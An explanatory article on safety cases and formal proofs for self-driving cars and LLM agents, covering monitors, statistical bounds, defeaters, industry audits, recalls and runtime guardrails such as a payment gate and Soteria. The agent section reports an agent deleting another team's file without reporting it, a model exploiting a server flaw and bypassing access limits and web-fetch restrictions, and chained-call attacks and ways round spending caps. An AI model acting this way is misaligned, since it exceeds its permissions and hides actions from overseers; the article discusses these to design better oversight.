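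The detail in the test records matters as well. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that allows or overrides each of a planner's proposals. It can fail by overriding a safe proposal or by allowing a dangerous one. In their example, 50,000 decisions include two failures of each type. If the log records only that four failures occurred, the assessor can't tell how often the monitor allows a dangerous proposal. Salako and Muhammad found that records that don't separate the two types of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

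Recording the type of failure takes some work. If the monitor overrides the planner and the car brakes safely, the outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the override, including how other drivers would have reacted, and that reconstruction depends on a model. A developer who wants to use these records in a safety case should therefore save the sensor data from before each override.

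Salako and Muhammad also describe two extensions by other researchers. The first links each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction of failure-free driving over a limited future period. A small fleet operates first, and its safe miles then help justify a larger one. The second carries confidence over from an earlier version of the software, provided the assessor has reason to believe the change was an improvement, and retraining a planner is not enough reason by itself.

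### Conformal and PAC bounds

Developers of learned components often offer another kind of statistical guarantee, which bounds how often an error exceeds some size. Conformal prediction is a simple way to calculate one. Suppose a developer records the detector's largest position error in each of 999 encounters with pedestrians, and uses the 990th smallest of these errors, 0.45 metres, as a threshold. Conformal prediction guarantees that the largest error in a new encounter will exceed this threshold with a probability of at most 1%.

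If the new encounter comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000, so it has a 10-in-1,000 chance of being one of the ten largest. This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it applies to a network of any size. In the pedestrian safety case, the result could support the assumption that position errors stay below half a metre. However, it would use up the whole allowance of one failed encounter in 100, so the developer would need a stricter bound and more recordings.

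The 1% is an average over both the new encounters and the sets of recordings the developer might have collected, so the rate for a particular set of 999 may be higher. About one developer in 15 following this procedure would get a threshold that new errors exceed more than 1.5% of the time.

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound explicitly accounts for the chance of unlucky recordings. It guarantees that, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of recordings, the error rate in new encounters is at most 1%. The developer can get this bound from the same 999 encounters by using the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th. This raises the threshold, perhaps to 0.6 metres, so the planner would need a wider margin. The $3/n$ rule is also a PAC bound, for a test with no failures. A PAC bound is usually the better choice for a safety case, because an assessor has to judge one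 particular set of recordings.

Both guarantees also average over conditions. If low sun on a wet road occurs in 1% of encounters, the detector could exceed its threshold every time in those conditions and never in any others, and the 1% bound would still be correct. A developer who wants a bound for low sun needs enough recordings made in low sun. Bounding rare failures also requires a lot of data, since a conformal bound of one in 100,000 takes at least 99,999 recorded encounters.

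The calculation must also count only independent examples. Ten thousand camera images from 50 encounters don't provide 10,000 of them, so the developer in the example took one error from each encounter. The recordings must also be separate from the training data, since a network usually makes smaller errors on examples it has learned from. Trying many versions on the same recordings weakens the bound for a similar reason. If a developer tests 100 finished planners on the same $n$ trials and picks one with no failures, the 95% bound on its failure rate is about $7.6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

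Neither guarantee is justified once the environment changes, because new encounters no longer come from the same source as the recordings. In a northern city where low sun on wet roads makes up 20% of encounters, the same detector could exceed its threshold 20% of the time. Developers can correct for a known change like this by giving more weight to the recordings that match the new city, but they cannot correct for a condition missing from the recordings.

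The environment can change even if the car stays in the same streets. Suppose the recordings come from cars whose planner slowed down early and kept well away from the kerb. A new planner passes pedestrians faster and at a closer distance, so the camera sees them from different angles and for less time. The detector's weights are the same, but the guarantee no longer applies to the old threshold. Before relying on the bound again, the developer has to record new encounters with the new planner or show that the change in driving does not increase the detector's errors.

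## Reviewing the safety case and keeping it valid in service

Even after a proof checker has confirmed a proof's logic, an assessor has to look for ways the car could still be unsafe. The order of the questions below matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless.

1. What exactly does the theorem state? The claim above it is often broader. A theorem about pedestrians whom the detector has reported does not support "the car always brakes for pedestrians".
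2. Is the verified model the deployed one? The assessor can pick a car from the fleet, copy the planner's file from it and ask the developer to run the verifier on that copy.
3. Does the property match the hazard? The assessor can repeat the developer's sorting of hazards, preferably with a list that the developer did not choose.
4. Who supports each assumption? The assessor should talk to the people named in the assumption register. A brake engineer may not know that a proof depends on 6 m/s².
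5. Does the evidence come from the conditions and versions in use? Braking tests on last year's tyres may not describe this year's fleet.
6. What would show the claim to be false? The developer should be able to name an observation, a threshold, the person who would notice, and what that person would do.

Developers find the last question hardest, because it asks them to plan for being wrong.

### Defeaters

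A bad answer to any of these questions gives the assessor a defeater. A defeater identifies a weakness in the argument, unlike a fault tree, which lists events that could cause an accident. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case claims that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

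Defeaters can challenge the claim, the evidence or the reasoning. In the pedestrian example, "unless the pedestrian sprints" would challenge the claim, and "unless nobody recorded any drives in rain" would challenge the evidence. "Unless the tests measured sensor failures per hour, when the argument needs them per encounter" would challenge the reasoning.

The developer can refute a defeater, change the system or the claim to remove it, or accept it as residual risk. For the sprinting pedestrian, the developer could show that almost nobody on these streets exceeds the assumed speed, raise the assumed speed in the proof and make the vehicle drive more slowly, or include encounters with sprinters in the budget of failed encounters.

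Gohar and colleagues found that developers record defeaters inconsistently, so later reviewers can't tell why someone dismissed one. From 46 publications they derived 16 requirements for a standard record called the "defeater card". The card records who raised the defeater and how, which version and component it concerns, where it applies, how serious it is, what the developer did about it, what risk remains and what should reopen it.

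Gohar and colleagues also want developers to keep a record of the challenges they rejected. Suppose a developer dismissed "unless people ride electric scooters on the pavement" because the city had banned scooters. If the city lifts the ban, the developer can see from the reason on the card that the challenge needs another look. So far, the cards have been used in only two case studies and have not been tried with working assessors. Developers can also produce a long list of resolved defeaters by choosing weak ones, so assessors should add their own.

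### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes defeaters a standard part of the safety case. It also restricts arguments to five kinds of step, which *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes. Each step can have a "side claim" stating why it is justified. The table applies the five kinds of step to the pedestrian example, with a neural network as the planner.

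| Step | Pedestrian example | Side claim |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion makes a vague claim specific | "Safe around pedestrians" becomes "at most one impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours", along with a stricter limit for faster impacts | These rates are acceptable |
| Decomposition splits a claim | The design is safe, and the real car departs from the model in at most one encounter in 100 | An impact cannot happen in any other way |
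| Substitution replaces a claim with a more useful one | "The planner brakes when it must" becomes "the network outputs full braking for every input in this region" | The region contains every situation that requires braking |
| Calculation derives a number | One encounter per 1,000 hours, times one in 100, gives one impact per 100,000 hours | The encounter rate is right for these roads |
| Evidence incorporation connects a result to a claim | "The verifier reported success" supports "the theorem is true" | The verifier is sound and ran on the deployed network |

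Most doubts about a proof belong in the right-hand column. A conventional diagram can leave these statements out, and then nobody has to defend them.

Under Assurance 2.0, reviewers also assess how strongly a piece of evidence favours the claim over its opposite. Suppose a sound planner passes 99% of ordinary road tests, and a planner that brakes too late for pedestrians passes 95%, because pedestrians rarely step out. A pass is 1.04 times as likely with the sound planner, so it is very weak evidence that a planner is sound. If the sound planner also passes 99% of tests in which a dummy steps into the road, but the faulty one passes only 20%, a pass in those tests is about five times as likely with the sound planner.

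Safety cases incorporate numerical uncertainty through reusable theories. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of one that links the probability that software has no faults to the software's reliability. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation for a "possibly perfect" monitor is of this kind, so a developer could cite it in a calculation step and focus on justifying its inputs.

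The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. That is a very high standard for a car in a city, where new kinds of vehicles keep appearing. In practice, the developer can aim for it at the review and then watch for new information.

### The temptation to confirm what the authors believe

Critics of safety cases, most prominently the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed serious fire hazards. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades,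 and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

A proof can make this worse. Once engineers have a proof that the car cannot hit the vehicle ahead, they have less reason to look for ways it might.

Waymo tries to counter the bias by separating roles. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who write Waymo's safety case are certified safety experts who did not develop or run its safety methods. The owners of those methods check that the descriptions are accurate, and another independent reviewer looks for bias. This should help, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

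Assurance 2.0 relies on authors to look for defeaters in their own work, and *A Scalable Framework* lists confirmation bias among the method's unsolved practical problems. It would probably be better to pay someone outside the project to look for defeaters, and to judge that person by what they find.

*Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023), from the self-driving truck company Aurora, argues instead that governments should not require safety cases, because companies would then write them to comply rather than to learn. The Nimrod inquiry gives this worry some support. But Aurora would be subject to the requirement, and voluntary safety cases can be just as biased.

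### How driverless developers argue in public

Aurora's framework has five main claims: the vehicle drives proficiently when everything works, fails safely, keeps improving, and withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. If a human operator is on board, for example, the case includes claims about hiring and training operators. Otherwise, Aurora has to show that the truck can reach a safe state by itself. Beuse and Lieu also recommend giving each claim a single owner, which would help an assessor with the fourth question above.

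Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a planner that learns from expert drivers within fixed rules called "invariants", such as stopping at red lights. A developer could try to prove that a planner never breaks such rules, but the evidence Aurora describes comes from tests, mostly in simulation. Its engineers recreated fatal crashes involving heavy trucks between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, Aurora's system could have been driving the truck that started the crash, and Aurora concluded that the system would have prevented all 29. These results are useful evidence about known human errors, but they cannot reveal crashes that only an automated truck would cause.

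*Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes* (Phoenix Chamber, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Aurora's trucks had driven 250,000 miles without a driver and without a collision attributed to the system. By the $3/n$ rule, this supports an upper limit on the rate of about one such collision per 83,000 miles, which is far too weak to support any claim about deaths. The safety case for Aurora's trucks therefore depends much more on simulation than on road miles.

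Waymo reviews each release against twelve criteria, including cybersecurity, traffic rules, interactions with pedestrians and cyclists, and how often the car gets stuck. For one criterion, Waymo compares how well its system and a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver avoid collisions in simulated conflicts. For another, it predicts the collision rate from observed or simulated collisions and near-collisions. None of the twelve requires a formal proof, and Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets.

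Waymo's managers weigh the twelve results together but don't combine them into one number, which Favarò and colleagues say is not currently achievable for such a complex system. Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, instead adds up the risks from driving software, vehicle faults and operations, including mistakes by remote staff, to estimate miles per collision, per injury and per death. These estimates must meet targets that Zoox describes as significantly safer than human driving.

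Zoox's approach makes it clearer when a release fails, but a guess about a rare event can go unnoticed in a total risk estimate alongside well-measured risks. Zoox partly admits this by testing rare emergencies separately, since they hardly affect the total. Waymo's approach keeps the weak evidence visible to its managers, but outsiders can't tell what combination of results would stop a release. Zoox's method has one advantage for assessing a proof, because the developer has to state how much the theorem reduces the estimated risk.

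The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework is a template for other companies. Wagner and Carlan divide its argument into "Live It Right" (company culture and management), "Engineer It Right" (design and testing) and "Operate It Right" (what happens on the road). They accept that a developer cannot show a low death rate before deployment. They argue for deploying anyway on the basis of engineering rigour, testing, safety culture and a commitment to respond to what the cars encounter.

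| Framework | Formal proof | Simulation | Road driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Fixed rules limit the planner, supported by tests | Most of the testing | Makes simulations realistic and supplies new scenarios |
| Waymo | Not among the twelve criteria | Tests collision avoidance and helps predict collision rates | Helps predict rates, then checks the predictions |
| Zoox | No stated role | Main source of the driving-risk estimate | Shows how common each situation is, final check before release |
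| Open Autonomy | Could support "Engineer It Right" | Early estimates of risk | Corrects the estimates as the fleet grows |

A developer with a strong proof should expect to use it to support part of a safety argument that rests mainly on tests. Waymo has by far the most road evidence.

### What the audits covered

Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed how Waymo writes claims, finds evidence and manages the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed it. They confirmed that the programme satisfies an industry guideline and ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a sound process, but it is not an independent finding that the cars are safe.

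Edge Case, the safety company behind the Open Autonomy framework, spent three months auditing Aurora's safety case in 2026. It reviewed the structure of the whole case and chose a sample of claims to check against the evidence. It concluded that the case was well structured, in line with industry practice and actively maintained.

In this audit, Edge Case examined the evidence more directly, but its independence is open to question. Aurora's chief executive sits on Edge Case's board, although Edge Case states that he does not help choose projects or influence reports. Edge Case had also reviewed the framework of Uber's self-driving unit, which Aurora adopted after buying the unit, as Wagner and Carlan recount. The framework it audited at Aurora was therefore derived from one it had already reviewed.

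If a safety case contains 500 claims, five of them badly flawed, an auditor who checks 50 at random will miss all five about 59% of the time. Since one false assumption can remove the support a proof provides, an auditor should check every assumption behind a proof and sample only the other claims.

### Two recalls and the claims that failed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the recall report that Cruise filed with NHTSA, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

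The failed claim was that the car moves to a safe state after a collision. It depended on the car being able to tell what kind of collision had happened and on nobody being underneath. A proof that the car always reaches the roadside after a side impact would have been correct but supported the wrong action.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Road testing would probably not have revealed the fault in time, but an assessor could have found it by asking what happens if someone is under the car. Assessors can check a safety case against reports from service only if those reports are complete. The regulator later fined Cruise for crash reports that left out the dragging.

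The other recall involved a prediction error. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across two lanes. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles.

Waymo attributed the error to the persistent mismatch between the directions the pickup and the tow truck were facing. The error contradicted the assumption that the software could predict where any vehicle ahead would go. A following-distance proof makes a similar assumption when it treats the vehicle ahead as travelling forwards in its lane. The second collision also shows that cars with the same software share its faults, so the fleet's 444 cars cannot be treated as independent drivers. A weekly review of incidents would have come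 too late to prevent that collision.

### Which changes void a proof

When developers change the car, they should first check whether the change affects something the theorem describes, such as the network's weights, the monitor's code or the equations of motion. If it does, they need a new proof. If the change affects only how well the real world matches an assumption, the theorem remains true, but they need new evidence that it applies to the car.

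| Change | Proof about the planner network's output | Proof about a monitor and fallback | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| New planner weights | Void | Valid | Intervention rate, and detector errors under the new driving style |
| New detector weights | Valid for the same reported inputs | Valid | Position errors and missed objects |
| New city | Valid | Valid | Pedestrian speeds, other drivers' braking, road surfaces, detector errors |
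| New sensor | Void if the network's inputs change | Valid if its inputs keep the same meaning | Range, delay and errors, including shared failures |
| New chip or compiler | Void if the proof depends on the old arithmetic | Void if it covers the compiled program | Timing under full load |
| Heavier vehicle or weaker brakes | Valid for single outputs | Void if the model includes the old figures as constants | Track tests |

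A proof written in symbols remains valid after more changes than one calculated for particular numbers. Suppose a developer deploys the car in a city with slippery hills, where it can brake at only 5 m/s² instead of 6. The proof of the RSS following distance holds for any braking rate that meets its conditions, so the developer only has to substitute the new value into the formula. In the earlier example at 30 m/s, the required gap rises from 41.8 to about 58 metres. The developer would have to rerun a reachable-set calculation made for 6 m/s².

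Commercial pressure makes such changes frequent. According to Phoenix Chamber, bad weather restricted Aurora's driverless trucks in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, so the company had a strong reason to extend its operational design domain to worse weather. Each extension requires another review of the assumptions about braking and detection.

Wagner and Carlan propose "live" safety cases, in which software links each claim to its evidence and detects which claims a change affects. The links always lead to the latest version of the evidence. That works for a fleet that updates all at once, but during a gradual rollout the latest proof may describe a network that half the cars don't have yet. The links should therefore record versions, so that each car has a matching proof.

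Zoox updates its safety case before every safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations. Waymo adds special reviews for large changes such as a new set of sensors. It also releases software gradually and limits how many miles the fleet drives and how those miles are distributed among cities, which reduces the harm if an assumption turns out to be false. Regulators have not settled how large an update must be before they review it again. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for the next phase of the UN work.

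### Testing assumptions with safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that warns the developer when a claim may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish it from evidence, which developers mostly collect before an assessment to show that a claim is true. Lagging indicators count harm and other outcomes, such as crashes. Leading indicators count things that may come before harm, such as sensor faults and missed detections, so they produce data much sooner. Manufacturers can also use both kinds in the in-service reports that R185 requires.

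A proof's assumptions make unusually clear leading indicators because each one already contains a limit. Suppose a following-distance proof assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s², and the safety case allows one exception per 100,000 miles. A fleet that drives a million miles a week should then see at most ten exceptions a week on average. If the true rate is at the limit, chance produces 18 or more in about one week in 70, so 18 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the true rate is twice the limit, the count reaches 18 in about 70% of weeks, so the developer would probably discover the false assumption within two weeks, perhaps before any crash.

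General indicators of danger are harder to interpret. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a study of them that the European Commission presented to the UN working group in October 2026. The study tested how well several indicators distinguish crashes from normal driving, using SHRP2, a set of recordings of American volunteers driving their own cars. The recordings include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, had an AUC of 0.883. Time to collision, which is that gap divided by the closing speed, had an AUC of 0.832.

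AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of crashes that the indicator flags against the share of normal driving that it flags by mistake, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so distance headway ranks about 88 in 100 such pairs correctly. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1.

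Time to collision may have scored lower because it ignores some obvious dangers. If one car follows another five metres behind, both travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is not closing and their time to collision is infinite, but the rear car will hit the front car if the front car brakes hard.

Both scores are good, but neither would make a reliable alarm. With an AUC of 0.88, a threshold might catch 80% of crashes and wrongly flag 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, then over a million stretches the indicator would catch eight of ten crashes and raise about 200,000 false alarms. The score also depends on the time between measurement and crash, since almost any indicator scores well in the last tenth of a second. It also comes from human drivers, and an automated car may keep different gaps and crash for different reasons.

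*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) similarly concludes that near-miss measures can rank how severe events are but cannot reliably estimate absolute risk, because countless events with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. TRL, a British transport research company, recommends combining leading and lagging indicators in *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, and notes that nobody can establish the link between leading indicators and risk before deployment. A developer can still use headway to notice that a new release follows other vehicles more closely than the last one, but shouldn't convert the change into a number of deaths.

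When an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer has to decide how much confidence to withdraw. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) points out that a qualitative defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, while numerical methods can express partial loss of confidence. Both are useful for assessing a proof's assumption. A few more exceptions to the assumption than allowed should raise the estimated failure rate, but if the software always mispredicts one type of vehicle, that should immediately defeat the claim for that type.

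Wagner and Carlan list grounding the fleet as a possible response, and admit that it is hard to balance safety against keeping the service running. The developer should decide on that balance before deployment, when there is no service to interrupt, and write the response next to the threshold in the safety case.

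## What carries over to general-purpose AI agents

A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools. It might read a customer's email, look up the order in a database and pay a refund. Some researchers want formal guarantees for such agents like those engineers seek for vehicles. Narrow limits on what an agent can do through a particular tool carry over well, but a proof that the agent is safe in general does not, because it would require a model of the world that nobody has.

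### What a vehicle proof needs and an agent may lack

Vehicle proofs start from a measurable state, such as the gap to the car ahead. Some of an agent's state is easier to measure than that. A payment system tracks exactly how much the agent has spent today, and a log can record every tool call. But much of what matters may not be logged. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A monitor could measure the free space, but it could protect the file only if some record showed who needed it.

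A proof also needs a model of how the state changes. For a car, the model is a set of equations of motion with limits on braking. For a software tool, it is a contract stating what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. A command that deletes a database entry does the same thing every time, so its contract can be more reliable than a model of tyres on a wet road. But no contract describes what happens after an agent sends an email, because that depends on who reads it.

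The property is often harder to write than the model. A formula can describe a collision, spending above a limit, or deleting a file that has no backup, but not an email that misleads its reader or a summary that leaves out the one important fact. For those, the developer has to prove a substitute property, and the gap between that property and the claim is usually wider than it is for cars.

An agent's simplest fallback, refusing the tool call, is often safer than braking in traffic, but a refusal can still do harm halfway through a task. Suppose an agent changing a passenger's flight cancels the old booking, and then a monitor blocks the new one because it costs more than the agent may spend. The monitor has enforced its limit correctly, but the passenger has no flight. To avoid this, someone has to check the whole plan before the agent cancels anything.

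### A spending cap that can be proved

Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices but wants it to spend at most 500 euros a day. A small program, the gate, holds the only password to the payment account and keeps a running total $S$ of the day's payments. When the agent asks to pay a positive amount $x$, the gate approves the payment only if

$$S + x \le 500,$$

and then adds $x$ to $S$. The total starts each day at zero and no approved payment can take it past 500, so the agent never spends more than 500 in a day, whatever it asks for. The proof doesn't mention the language model, so it remains valid if the company switches to a different one. This is run-time assurance with a very simple monitor.

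The proof assumes that every payment passes through the gate. If the agent finds a card number in an old email, it can pay on a supplier's website without going through the gate. All requests must also share one counter. If a company starts 20 copies of the agent, each with its own gate and a separate counter that allows 500, the combined cap is 10,000.

The gate must also check and update the total in one uninterrupted step. Suppose the agent has already spent 100 and two requests for 300 arrive at the same moment. If the check and update are separate steps, the gate could compare each request with the old total of 100 and approve both, bringing the day's spending to 700. The wording of the cap also matters, because if the day ends at midnight, the agent can spend 500 at 23:59 and another 500 two minutes later.

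The evidence for these assumptions comes from ordinary engineering. The company can search for other passwords and cards within the agent's reach, send the gate thousands of simultaneous requests, and compare the bank statement with the gate's total every evening. The bank statement is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the gate. If it shows a payment that the gate never approved, an assumption has failed.

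Neither one gate nor two can show that the company wanted a payment, since ten payments of 50 euros to a fraudster would satisfy the cap. The cap does support a claim about the size of the loss, though. If someone reviews the payments once a week, the company can lose at most 3,500 euros through this account between reviews. To support a claim that it wanted the payments, the company could make the gate pay only invoices that match an order an employee has approved. A proof could show that the gate enforces this rule, but not that the employee read the order.

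### Agents that find a way around the limit

A capable agent trying to finish a task may get around a limit by a route its designers overlooked, whereas a car's planner doesn't look for ways to disconnect its monitor. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Claude also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

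Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That restriction is much easier to support in a safety case than a list of forbidden addresses, because an engineer can confirm that a machine has no internet connection but can't list every address that might redirect to a forbidden page.

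The proof about the payment gate still holds when the model changes, but the assumption that every payment passes through the gate may have been true only because the old model didn't find another route. The company should therefore test whether each new model can bypass the gate, even if the gate's code hasn't changed.

### Enforcing written policies

Many company policies concern the order of actions rather than a single number. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, formalise an airline's rule that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. Slightly simplified, the formula is

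$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{CheckNotFlown}:\quad c' \prec c,\;\; \text{id}(c') = \text{id}(c),\;\; \text{result}(c') = \text{true}.$$

Before cancelling any reservation, the agent must check that reservation and confirm that none of its flights has been flown. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from the reservation record, so the agent cannot invent it.

A monitor that looks at one call at a time can't enforce rules about sequences of calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) cites a set of attacks called STAC that succeed more than 90% of the time by combining individually harmless calls. For example, an agent may have permission to read a customer list, compress a file and send an attachment, but together these steps can leak the list. The paper proposes using an existing monitoring program to check the whole history of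 calls against rules in temporal logic. *VIGIL* (2026) similarly uses an automated solver at each decision to check whether the recorded history is consistent with the policy.

Some rules concern where data is as well as when the agent acts. For example, an agent may put a confidential file in a private folder, and someone may later move that folder into a shared one. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) combines three kinds of check, including checks on timing and on what contains what. In simulations of casualty evacuation, military supply and one civilian task, all three together stopped every attack, with no observed false alarms. With only one or two kinds, a substantial share of attacks succeeded.

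Soteria adds a verified plan to the monitor. A language model first turns the written policy into formulas, which people check and correct. For each task, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language. Before the agent calls any tool, the program verifier Dafny tries to prove that the plan meets every tool's contract, can't get stuck and follows the policy on every path. If the proof fails, the agent gets a description of the problem and may try again up to eight times. In one example, the verifier rejects a plan that checks that the passenger booked within the last 24 hours but doesn't check whether any flights have already been flown.

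The agent can still depart from a verified plan, and some plans are never fully verified. A monitor therefore checks each call against the same formulas and blocks any call that would violate them. When a call is blocked, the agent uses the plan to find another way to finish the task.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 airline, retail and office tasks with four language models. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini and for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four. With Soteria, no run broke any of the formalised rules.

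| Model and tasks | Runs that broke a rule, no guardrail | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Completed without breaking a rule, no guardrail | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 36.0% | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 14.0% | 27.2% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, office | 58.1% | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 18.0% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
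| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 12.3% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, office | 44.2% | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Three competing guardrails all let some violations through. On average, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. It cost more on the airline and retail tasks, where the agent makes a new plan each time the customer replies. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents instead of 32.

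He et al. conclude that developers don't have to trade safety against usefulness. That is true of the airline and retail tasks, but on the office tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without a guardrail and only 18.6% with Soteria. A company that cares about the rules won't count the extra completions without Soteria as successes, but it will notice that the agent finishes less work with it.

The count of zero violations mainly confirms that the monitor works, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. It doesn't show that the formulas capture the policy. They corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing their results. A company using Soteria for a new purpose would at first have no such results to learn from, so its safety case would need an independent review of the formulas against the written policy.

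Soteria's guarantee comes from its monitor, while its plans help the agent recover from blocked calls. In tests with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verifying the plans reduced violations only from 13 to 10. Adding a library of pre-verified procedures left 12, and adding the monitor brought the number to zero.

The plan also covers rules about what must happen later, such as an office rule that requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor can block a forbidden action but can't make the agent perform a required one, whereas the verifier can at least reject a plan that omits this step.

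Simpler gates can also make an agent more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests short Python checks on a call's arguments and the database's state. These checks raised task success in some cases by blocking actions that would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. A developer with a few clear rules may not need Soteria's planner.

### Guaranteed safe AI

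Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious version of this idea in 2024, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification in the world model. The payment gate fits this description, and its world model is a single number. They want to extend the method to far more capable systems, for which the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than could really happen.

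The main objection is that nobody has an adequate world model for most of the work people want agents to do. Suppose the specification is that an agent's emails never cause anyone to lose money through deception. The world model would have to predict how each reader responds. If it instead allows for every possible response, any email could lead to a loss, and only an agent that sends no emails can meet the specification.

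Developers of self-driving cars assume limits on other drivers' behaviour, but there is no comparable list of limits for people who read emails.

Learning the world model from data doesn't remove the difficulty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can all lead to unsafe decisions.

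Planning can also magnify small errors in the world model. Suppose the model wrongly rates one plan in 1,000 as safe, and a planner compares 10,000 plans. About ten dangerous plans will appear safe. If the model also predicts unusually good results for them, perhaps because they break a rule it doesn't include, the planner will choose one of them. A model that is right about 99.9% of plans could therefore be wrong about the plan the agent carries out.

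Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not be complete, because how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. This is a good answer for the payment gate, which can limit spending without modeling invoices or fraud. It is weaker for the emails, because the harm they cause depends on their readers, whom the simplified model would leave out.

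Developers can sometimes change an agent's task so that a formal proof can cover its output. For example, an agent could draft emails freely while a separate program sends only approved templates with a customer's name and order number filled in. A proof could then cover every email sent. The agent would be less useful, and whoever approves the templates would have to make sure none of them is misleading.

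Soteria has the three parts of guaranteed safe AI on a small scale, with tool contracts as the world model, policy formulas as the specification and Dafny as the verifier. In one set of airline tests, Dafny fully verified 65 of 68 plans, while the researchers spent a few hours on each set of tasks reading policies and checking formulas. In these tests, it was easier to get a proof than to make sure it covered the right requirements.

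*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn world models that engineers can also analyse formally. It cites early results, such as learned models with a measurable error, but presents the full system as a vision for future agents. Formal guarantees published so far for language-model agents cover chosen tools and written rules, and none covers everything an agent might do with open web access.

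### Arguing that a model cannot do serious harm

Developers of general-purpose models have borrowed the safety case from older industries, but they usually support it with tests rather than proofs. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early and influential proposal, lists sixteen arguments that a developer could combine. It rates each one on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could give and whether it would still work for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three.

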